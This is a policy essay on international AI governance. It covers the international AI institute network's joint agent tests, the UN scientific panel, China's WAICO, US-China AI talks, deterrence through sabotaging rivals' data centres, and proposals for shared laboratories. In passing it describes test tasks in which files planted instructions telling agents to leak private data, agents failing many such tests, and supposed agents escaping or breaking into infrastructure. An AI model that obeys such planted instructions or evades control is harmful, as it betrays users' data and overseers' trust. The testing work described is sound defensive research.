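Governments already do some of the technical work that such a standard would need. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States belong to the network of AI institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that they completed their first guide to best practice in July 2026. The American institute has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's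 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The network had published three joint testing exercises by November 2026. In the second, which Singapore led, institutes tested how well safeguards hold up in different languages, as Vij, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. In the third and largest, nine members, all except the United States, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

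Singapore led the half of that exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes adapted tasks from public collections, added ten that Kenya had written, and gave them all to two models in nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a few, the agent had to notice the danger itself. For example, a user asked it to post some tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew each language checked the judgements.

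The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best result was about 99%, though the models and questions were different. The judging models' verdicts differed from those of the human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases, and in most languages the models were too lenient.

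An agent could fail these tests without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent task or, in the vaguer tasks, by being unable to use the tools. A law requiring a pass rate of "at least 80%" would therefore penalize these failures along with dangerous behavior, unless it scored the two separately.

Britain led the other half, which covered hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models ten attempts at each task in two sets of security challenges, then changed the settings one at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Software faults in the test environment turned up in 13% to 40% of failed tasks, so the scores may have been too low.

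Whether a capability threshold works depends on details like these. If duties begin at a certain score and a developer can choose the test settings, it can keep its model below that score without making the model any safer. States would have to agree on the settings, the number of attempts and the treatment of faults as well as the score. No government has much reason to do this dull work for everyone else, which seems to me the strongest practical argument for giving the job to an international body.

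Deciding what counts as a failure is also partly a political choice. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A test that marked down every answer about hacking would have penalised the model that helped Hugging Face.

A shared test would also need to stay secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for the American institute, told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, so governments need questions that no model has seen. His company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is sound. An international body could publish its methods and keep the questions confidential, though its members would have to trust each other not to leak them.

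Whoever runs the tests also has more say than those who contribute to them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, including Trager, traced each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating results to writing tasks, but the published record does not show it running a model. Adan and colleagues add that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. Still, their findings leave the network some way from the Finnish-Norwegian Call's promise of trusted evaluation for countries in all regions.

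### Too weak or too strong

Critics attack the middle position from opposite sides. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks it would change too little. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

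Spielkamp is right about the speed, and the missed deadline for the Seoul thresholds is a bad precedent for voluntary standards. But his approach also needs standards. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent will want to know what careful testing looks like, and an agreed test would help the prosecutor. Countries can also make an international standard binding within their borders by adopting it into law, which the body that wrote it cannot do.

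Even the American government may need an international body that sets standards and tests models. At the White House in late September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. The pledge is voluntary, and an auditor still needs standards to measure a company's practices against.

A more serious worry is that the tests are not yet good enough for an international body to rely on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. If an international body endorsed a weak test, a company could defend itself after an accident by citing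 its pass. The body would have to state plainly what each test cannot show and replace tests quickly when better ones appear.

Kratsios and others who distrust global governance fear that a standards body would turn into a regulator. The Finnish-Norwegian Call gives them some reason for this fear. Once states must meet when a model crosses a threshold, somebody will propose that the company pause until they have met, and Støre's comparison with the nuclear agency makes such a proposal easier to imagine. The founders could guard against this by requiring each member to ratify any new power separately, which would protect governments from a secretariat that interpreted its mandate broadly.

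If trade rules make certification a condition of buying AI chips, a small state that needs the chips has to meet the standard, even though no international official can punish it. The scheme then amounts to centralised oversight, with one authority setting the rules and the members' customs officers enforcing them. The United States could refuse a certificate and keep its chips, but Kenya could not, and Kenya has had no documented part in running the models in the joint tests so far.

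## The case for bodies open to every state

Kenya's small part in the joint tests illustrates a wider complaint. Many governments argue that because AI affects people everywhere, the few countries that build it have no right to write the rules by themselves. They add that most of the world lacks the computing power, skills and models to benefit from AI, and that this problem is as urgent as safety.

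António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table," Xinhua reported. Mia Mottley focused more on access, saying in Bridgetown that each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Kazakhstan's government also gave access as a reason for joining a new AI organisation in Shanghai, hoping to narrow the technology gap and learn from other countries' practice, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

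Supporters of bodies open to every state want countries to have both access to AI and a say in how it is governed. Michael Kratsios's export programme would give poorer countries American technology but no say in how American companies develop it. A UN forum gives every country a say but cannot supply chips. Access helps countries use their say, because officials who have never run a large model will struggle to judge a proposed rule for one. Access without a say is also insecure, as foreign customers found in June 2026 when an American order cut them off from Anthropic's newest models.

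### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a forum on AI in the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. They settled the terms eleven months later in the Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025).

The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise existing research in a yearly report, but do not tell governments which policies to adopt. Governments discuss that report and their own policies at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where companies, academics and campaigners also take part.

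Neither can make a company hand over data or make a state change its laws. The General Assembly could not have given them that power, because its own resolutions are only recommendations, except on the UN's budget and organisation.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the report presents evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Those subjects received much less attention at Bletchley. The panel has also addressed the most advanced systems, publishing a brief on loss of human control in September.

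Guterres announced four initiatives in Geneva: a pledge on children's safety, a network for building AI skills, a Global Fund for AI, and a scheme for openness about AI's environmental effects. Hickok and her co-authors see these as evidence of a growing international consensus. Their assessment may be generous, because they work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had itself proposed a UN panel. A Secretary-General cannot compel anyone to pay into the fund, and Guterres's successor will have to find the donors.

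### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 and called it an answer to poorer countries' demands for help with the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

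Eight more states signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to CCTV News's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the number of founders at 38. *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026), a supporter's account, describes the first 29 signatories as all from the Global South. This uses the term loosely, since they included Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

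WAICO is open to every state, but no member of the G7 or the EU has joined. India stayed out too, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in the summer. Nearly all frontier developers are based in four countries, of which only China has joined.

WAICO's broad aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its more specific functions include aligning technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

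Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, and Anna Sytnik explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство* how WAICO would work. It has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, and none has to accept arbitration.

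If all 38 founders voted, 26 could therefore adopt a decision over China's objection, which is a real concession by the country that proposed the organisation. But equal votes for governments give each person in a small country more weight than each person in a large one. Dominica, with about 70,000 inhabitants, would have the same vote as Indonesia, with more than 280 million. A seat also does little for citizens who cannot vote out the government that fills it. An equal voice is still better than none for a small country, but it does not fully answer Kratsios's point about accountable lawmakers.

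WAICO was barely operating by late 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, before any other founder. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, presented the ratification as a sign of China's commitment to setting up the organisation, which implies that the work was unfinished. According to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, Russia's government had accepted the agreement by 18 November but still had to notify Beijing.

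It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says it takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the two may have been confused.

Alongside the launch, Xi Jinping promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. China would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and promote its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review. China made these promises, not WAICO, so the council has no vote on them.

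They are also modest. If the other 37 founders shared all the training places equally, each would get about 27 a year, and some of those places would be at seminars.

Xiong cites Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai, who distinguishes between letting poorer countries use a finished product and working with them to build the ability to make one. By that test, the weather system is closer to a finished product. It could still save many lives, and a country threatened by floods may reasonably care more about getting a warning than about who wrote the software.

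### Sharing computing power

Computing power is harder to share than training, because somebody has to buy the chips and decide who may use them. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, proposes a jointly run pool of computing power in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). He calls his design WAICO, but it differs a good deal from the organisation of that name that states founded. The pool would have a separate agreement with its own voting rules, and would answer to the main council. Advanced countries would also pay into a fund for transferring technology. Developers who used public money to build high-risk systems would have to share technology as a condition of their licence.

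The regional pools that participants in Bridgetown proposed would be too small to produce a frontier model, but they could let a university adapt a published model to a local language. They could also let Kenya run safety tests as well as write questions for them, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

In Huang's account of CERN, members contribute according to national income, a council sets the budget, and a scientific committee assesses the experiments. A computing pool could copy most of this. But if a committee awarded computing time purely on scientific merit, experienced laboratories would probably win most of it, so the founders would need to reserve a share for the countries the pool was meant for.

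Export controls are a bigger obstacle. A WAICO pool that ran on American chips and was open to Chinese users could easily break the rules on rented chips that the United States tightened in November. Iran and Cuba, which face much broader American restrictions, are also founders. WAICO could use Chinese chips instead, though these are less advanced. A Caribbean or African pool with only local users would have less trouble buying American chips, so the Bridgetown version looks easier to build.

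### China's position

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game", according to dpa-AFX. In a clear reference to the United States, which he did not name, he accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead and of forcing other countries to choose their technology over China's.

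Fu's main practical objection to exclusive groups was that they split technical standards. Systems built to different standards may not work together, which he argued endangers both security and smaller countries' progress. He asked all countries to cooperate and support open-source development. He also wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

That last request would fit national regulation as well as an international body. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu expressed China's support for a central UN role more clearly in his remarks to the Council a year earlier. WAICO complicates that support a little, because it is separate from the UN. Guterres does not seem to object. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023.

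According to dpa-AFX, Fu asked for nothing that would slow the development of AI. Economic Daily warned against delay in governing AI, not in developing it. China has an obvious reason to dislike a general slowdown, since it would be stopping while the United States was ahead. Many WAICO members would also find it odd to ask for less AI after joining an organisation meant to spread it. Campaigners for a moratorium therefore can't count China's enthusiasm for global governance as support.

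China's interests do not make its argument wrong. Poor countries lack computing power, and a model that anyone can download is useful to them whatever the developer's motives. But Fu's complaint about groups that divide the world would be stronger if WAICO's work on standards included the countries that make most of the other systems. Even if its members agreed on excellent standards, two sets could remain in use. The absent governments are partly to blame, because the organisation would admit them.

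### One country's influence

Critics see WAICO mainly as a way for China to gain influence. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, analysts told Reuters that China was combining cheap, open-weight models with a coalition built on access and training. The article describes WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of minerals, chips and other AI technology.

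The agreement gives them some grounds for concern. Sytnik, who sits on an expert council on Russia's role in the BRICS group of emerging economies, points out that equal votes on the council do not guarantee an equal part in preparing its decisions. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official treaty records. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and form the secretariat, but no rule requires the chair to rotate.

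Money could matter more, because WAICO may accept voluntary funds from governments, companies and individuals on top of yearly contributions if the council approves. Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share, requires no public register of gifts and has no special procedure for conflicts of interest. It also creates no permanent, independent scientific body. If a Chinese company paid for a programme and its engineers helped draft a technical standard there, a small delegation with no engineers of its own would have little to check the draft against before voting.

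Supporters reply that every organisation needs a host, and that the UN's headquarters are in New York. They also note that China gave up a veto, which it did not have to do in an organisation it had proposed. Open models also limit China's hold over other members, because Beijing can't withdraw a copy that a ministry has already downloaded, though it could still stop supplying updates and chips.

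Members may also be using China as much as China is using them. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko expects WAICO to help sell Russian technology abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Kazakhstan joined the American group Pax Silica in June and WAICO a month later, which gives it two possible suppliers. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both groups could lose their place in Pax Silica. If Washington follows through, countries like Kazakhstan will have to choose, and American policy will have helped make WAICO look more like a Chinese bloc.

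The suspicion is reasonable, but the record is too short to confirm it. WAICO's members could reduce the danger by limiting any one donor's share, publishing all contributions, rotating the chair and appointing independent scientists. China's decision to accept or reject such rules would be better evidence than its speeches.

### Slow decisions and reluctant members

The UN bodies are less exposed to one government's influence, but they are slow. More than 21 months passed between the Pact for the Future and the first Global Dialogue, which was only a two-day meeting. WAICO took less than a year from proposal to signature, largely because one government pushed it and offered to host it. Letting a powerful state lead may be the quickest way to found a universal body, but it also makes other states distrust that body.

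Reluctant members are the other problem. Huang concedes that the IAEA's founding statute took many years to conclude and that the agency's members often deadlock because their interests differ. He proposes starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and procedures. States would then add firmer duties in separate protocols as they became ready.

Aviation offers another way to deal with a reluctant member. A state that departs from an ICAO standard has to notify the organisation. It can't stop other states from adopting the standard, and they can see where it falls short. Huang thinks this openness did much to make states comply. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that did not require a particular safety test would at least have to say so.

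Voting also lets these bodies make decisions when some members disagree. The General Assembly can pass a resolution despite American opposition, and WAICO's council can decide by a two-thirds vote. But the majority can't make the losing side carry out a decision.

This weakness matters little for much of what these bodies are supposed to do. Forty scientists can write a report before 193 governments agree on its policy implications, donors can pay for a computing pool without waiting for everyone to contribute, and a training fund doesn't need US consent. So the case for universal membership is strongest for information and access, which are also what poorer countries mostly ask for.

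The case for open bodies is much weaker for limits on frontier development. Even if all 38 founders of WAICO voted for such a limit, American companies would have no duty to follow it. The same is true of a vote by a large majority in the General Assembly. A successful framework convention would still leave each state free to refuse the protocol that set the limits, so the United States and China could both sign the convention, stay out of the protocol and continue development as before.

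## The case for starting with a few states

If the United States and China can ignore a limit that everyone else adopts, an agreement between those two may be more useful at first than a treaty among all the rest. Supporters of starting with a few states argue that training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which few countries have. A government without the chips couldn't break a limit on large training runs, so it doesn't need to sign at first. A small group also has fewer members who can veto a decision, and they can bargain over what they fear from one another.

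The Partial Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging precedent, up to a point. After wider talks had stalled for years, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it among themselves in under two weeks in July 1963, then opened it to all states. More than a hundred joined. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the treaty still ended most of the fallout because its three founders had been doing nearly all of the testing.

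### Who has the computing power

AI computing power is about as concentrated as nuclear testing was. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counted the large clusters that could be identified up to March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the data and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and secret clusters are the most likely to be missing.

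Ownership is concentrated too. The New York Times reported in June 2025, using data from Oxford University, that only about 30 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. These figures are well over a year old, and companies have installed many more chips since, so the exact shares have probably changed.

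If the shares are still roughly right, a limit on large training runs that the United States and China both followed would cover about nine-tenths of the hardware. A limit followed only by the United States and its allies would cover more than three-quarters, but it would leave out China, the country American officials cite when they explain why their own companies can't slow down.

The same figures are much less relevant to misuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a modest number of rented chips almost anywhere, and an agreement between the two largest owners of hardware wouldn't cover that person. Better algorithms also keep reducing the hardware that a given ability requires, so the group of states that matter will grow. The argument therefore supports having a few states go first, and its proponents still need to explain how the others would join.

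### Washington and Beijing, September to November 2026

The two governments had talked about AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

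In early September 2026, the United States and China were preparing their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In the meetings just before the leaders' summit, he pressed for a channel through which each country could warn the other of AI incidents.

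Trump and Xi agreed to that channel, and to a regular dialogue, during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places AI seventh of eight items and calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese list doesn't mention any agreement on the term.

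The two accounts nearly match in substance. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The difference in names does no harm while the two sides are only talking. It could matter in a later text that set limits, because a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense would not cover today's models.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

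Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. On AI, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

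After the Americans got home, Trump gave more specific news, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a change, since he had argued that regulation would help China. But nobody announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

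Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. In remarks quoted by Reuters, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would violate the first version, but might not violate the second if a person had ordered the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come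 to rely on the machine's recommendation. The Lima understanding was narrower, but an officer could tell which decision it covered.

The Shenzhen meeting added a spoken promise about weapons and a promise of guardrails to the September agreement. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks give an opening date for the incident channel. Trump and Xi should have another chance in mid-December, when both expect to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

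### What the channel would carry

Before the September summit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Bessent has said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, so it is unclear whether a stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent or a market crash caused by trading software would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that they also haven't said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

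The clearest use of an arrangement among a few states is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. OpenAI's agents have already done something similar in Australia. If they did it to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government was behind it, and LaRoche sees no settled way for Washington to assure Beijing that it wasn't.

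The hotline between Washington and Moscow served this purpose. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain that aircraft heading across the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, not to join the war. But a hotline works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and said that China had declined.

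A warning would also have to be believable. A government might be tempted to delay reporting an escaped agent, since the report would admit a failure and might reveal how good its models are. It might also be tempted to use the channel to disown an attack it had ordered. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described might help, since officials who know how the other country tests its models can better judge its account.

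The September texts do not limit the size of training runs, the release of models or the sale of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same preview of the talks, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve discussions. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Even so, the channel is probably the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on about AI. But it is weak evidence for the hope that a small agreement will grow into limits. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and both built many more in between.

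### Threats in place of an agreement

Some strategists think rivals can restrain each other without agreeing on anything. The best-known statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Suppose one state starts a project to build AI capable enough to dominate everyone else. If it succeeds and keeps control of the AI, it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, they may suffer along with everyone else. Either outcome gives them a reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb it. A government that expects this response should decide that the project isn't worth starting.

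Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the great powers. To make it safer, they suggest that governments tell each other which actions would bring which response, and build large data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want states to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, so their plan includes some cooperation, but it needs no inspectors or treaty. MIRI's draft treaty also allows strikes on data centres, as a last resort against a state that has broken an agreed rule. Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

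Critics mostly doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close to dominance in AI. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, and its meaning is clear, but no instrument can detect that a rival is a few months from dominance. A new data centre might be for a chatbot, and an important advance might be a better algorithm that leaves no trace visible from outside. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposed trigger, roughly the point at which AI systems improve AI with little human help, was too ambiguous and might come too late. Companies hand over their research to AI gradually, so there may be no particular day when a rival could say that this point had been reached.

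A government in that position risks attacking an ordinary commercial project and starting a war, or waiting for better evidence until the other side is too strong to attack. The threat of attack also gives each state a reason to bury its data centres and scatter its chips, which makes its progress even harder to see.

A defender could answer that nuclear deterrence held even though its limits were also vague, and that spies are good at getting into technology companies. That is fair, and fear of sabotage might well discourage a government from announcing a crash programme. But vague limits were tolerable in the Cold War partly because a nuclear attack was unmistakable. It also seems to me that threats of sabotage would make the US-China channel more necessary than it is now. If a large training run failed for no obvious reason, one government would have to ask the other whether it was responsible,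 and have some reason to believe the answer.

### Laboratories that states would share

A group of states could also build something together. This is usually called "a CERN for AI", a name that covers two very different plans.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European research centre that would cost about €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for computing power. By comparison, CERN spends well under €2 billion a year. The centre would work on trustworthy AI and try to keep Europe near the frontier, with room for close partners such as Britain and Switzerland. If European governments found the money, they could start it without American or Chinese agreement, and nobody else would have to stop their own work. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen also compared the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" to CERN, but the fund for them was €20 billion,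 and their main purpose is to supply computing power to companies and researchers.

CERN is a slightly awkward model even for this plan. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that built very capable models would have to keep some results secret, and member governments would ask about military uses.

The other plan, which Miotti supports, is a single facility that would replace the competing developers. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out this proposal. The plan's supporters expect that researchers with no competitor could take as long as safety required. The drawback is that everything would depend on one institution's judgement and on whoever controlled it.

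Setting up a single AI project would be even harder, because the United States would have to close the frontier work of its own leading companies. It proposed something comparable for nuclear energy in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A single AI project would face the same dispute over who shuts down first.

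#### Weighted votes

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, looked for a design that the leading country might accept. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they examine Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide communications satellite system. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964. Members paid for shares, and their votes depended on the size of their shares.

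The American share of the vote was 61% at first, so under a simple majority rule the United States could have decided everything alone. But on important matters, a proposal needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others, about a third of the remaining votes, so neither the Americans nor their partners could pass one alone. These rules were interim, and the members negotiated permanent ones while the system was already running. The permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40%. Membership later passed a hundred countries.

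If an AI body started with a few states, the United States could join without handing control to a majority of other states, and its allies would get some influence over a project that might otherwise go ahead without them. Starting on interim terms would also save years. Countries that were left out would object, though they could be admitted later, as happened with Intelsat.

The comparison is weaker on bargaining power. The Americans could not have built a useful telephone network alone, because an international call needs equipment at both ends. They can train a model without foreign partners, except the few that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Those few, chiefly Taiwan and the Netherlands, would have a strong claim to votes. A member outvoted on whether to run a dangerous model could also lose far more than the money at stake in a vote on a satellite contract, and it would have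 agreed in advance that it could be outvoted.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist, but an American-led AI project and a Chinese one would be in a race between governments, without the companies' caution and commercial motives. Weighted voting could bring China in only if it accepted a minority share or the United States gave up its majority, and neither looks likely.

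#### Is a shared laboratory a distraction?

Some advocates of a treaty think that governments should not build a new laboratory at all. They argue that the danger lies in what existing developers are building, which a new laboratory would not change. OpenAI and its Chinese competitors could ignore a laboratory that stayed behind the frontier, and one that reached the frontier would be another competitor in the race. Only a laboratory with a monopoly would avoid both problems, and that would first require a treaty banning everyone else. They add that ministers have limited time and money for AI, and that a laboratory is tempting because it offers jobs, buildings and prestige, while a treaty offers mostly restrictions.

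The argument is sound against the single project, which would be just another developer unless it came with a ban, and most of the benefit would then come from the ban. Against the European centre, the argument depends much more on its last premise, that a laboratory takes effort away from a treaty. Research ministries pay for laboratories and diplomats negotiate treaties, so the overlap may be small, although heads of government would certainly have to spend time on a €35 billion decision. A centre that concentrated on safety could also produce things a treaty needs, such as tests that reliably show when a model is dangerous. The Brussels plan is harder to defend on those grounds, because most of its budget would buy the computing power to keep up with the companies.

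## Can firms and states hold back without an agreement?

Advocates of a treaty mostly assume that nobody will hold back for long without one. Whether they are right depends on what a company or government would gain by racing while its rival held back. A small game with invented numbers illustrates this. Two sides, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

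| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise wouldn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word. Only enforcement would help, for example if an authority took 2 points from any side that raced. Each side would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

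If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it had built, A does best by holding back as long as B does the same. (If success is worth 4 and a disaster 0, a 50% chance of disaster lowers the average to 2, and any chance above 25% lowers it below 3.) If B races, A still does better by racing too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The two sides could therefore end up in a race that neither wants, because each fears the other will race. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. An international body might then only need to tell each side what the other is doing.

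Much of the dispute over international bodies is about which of these games describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it. It argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further, using a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

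But each side acts on its own estimate of the payoffs. If A thinks a lone racer gets 2 and B thinks a lone racer gets 4, B will race, and A will race too because it expects B to. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start the race. This may be why Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who think superintelligence could kill everyone, including its builders, still want inspectors and penalties.

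### How rivalry changes caution

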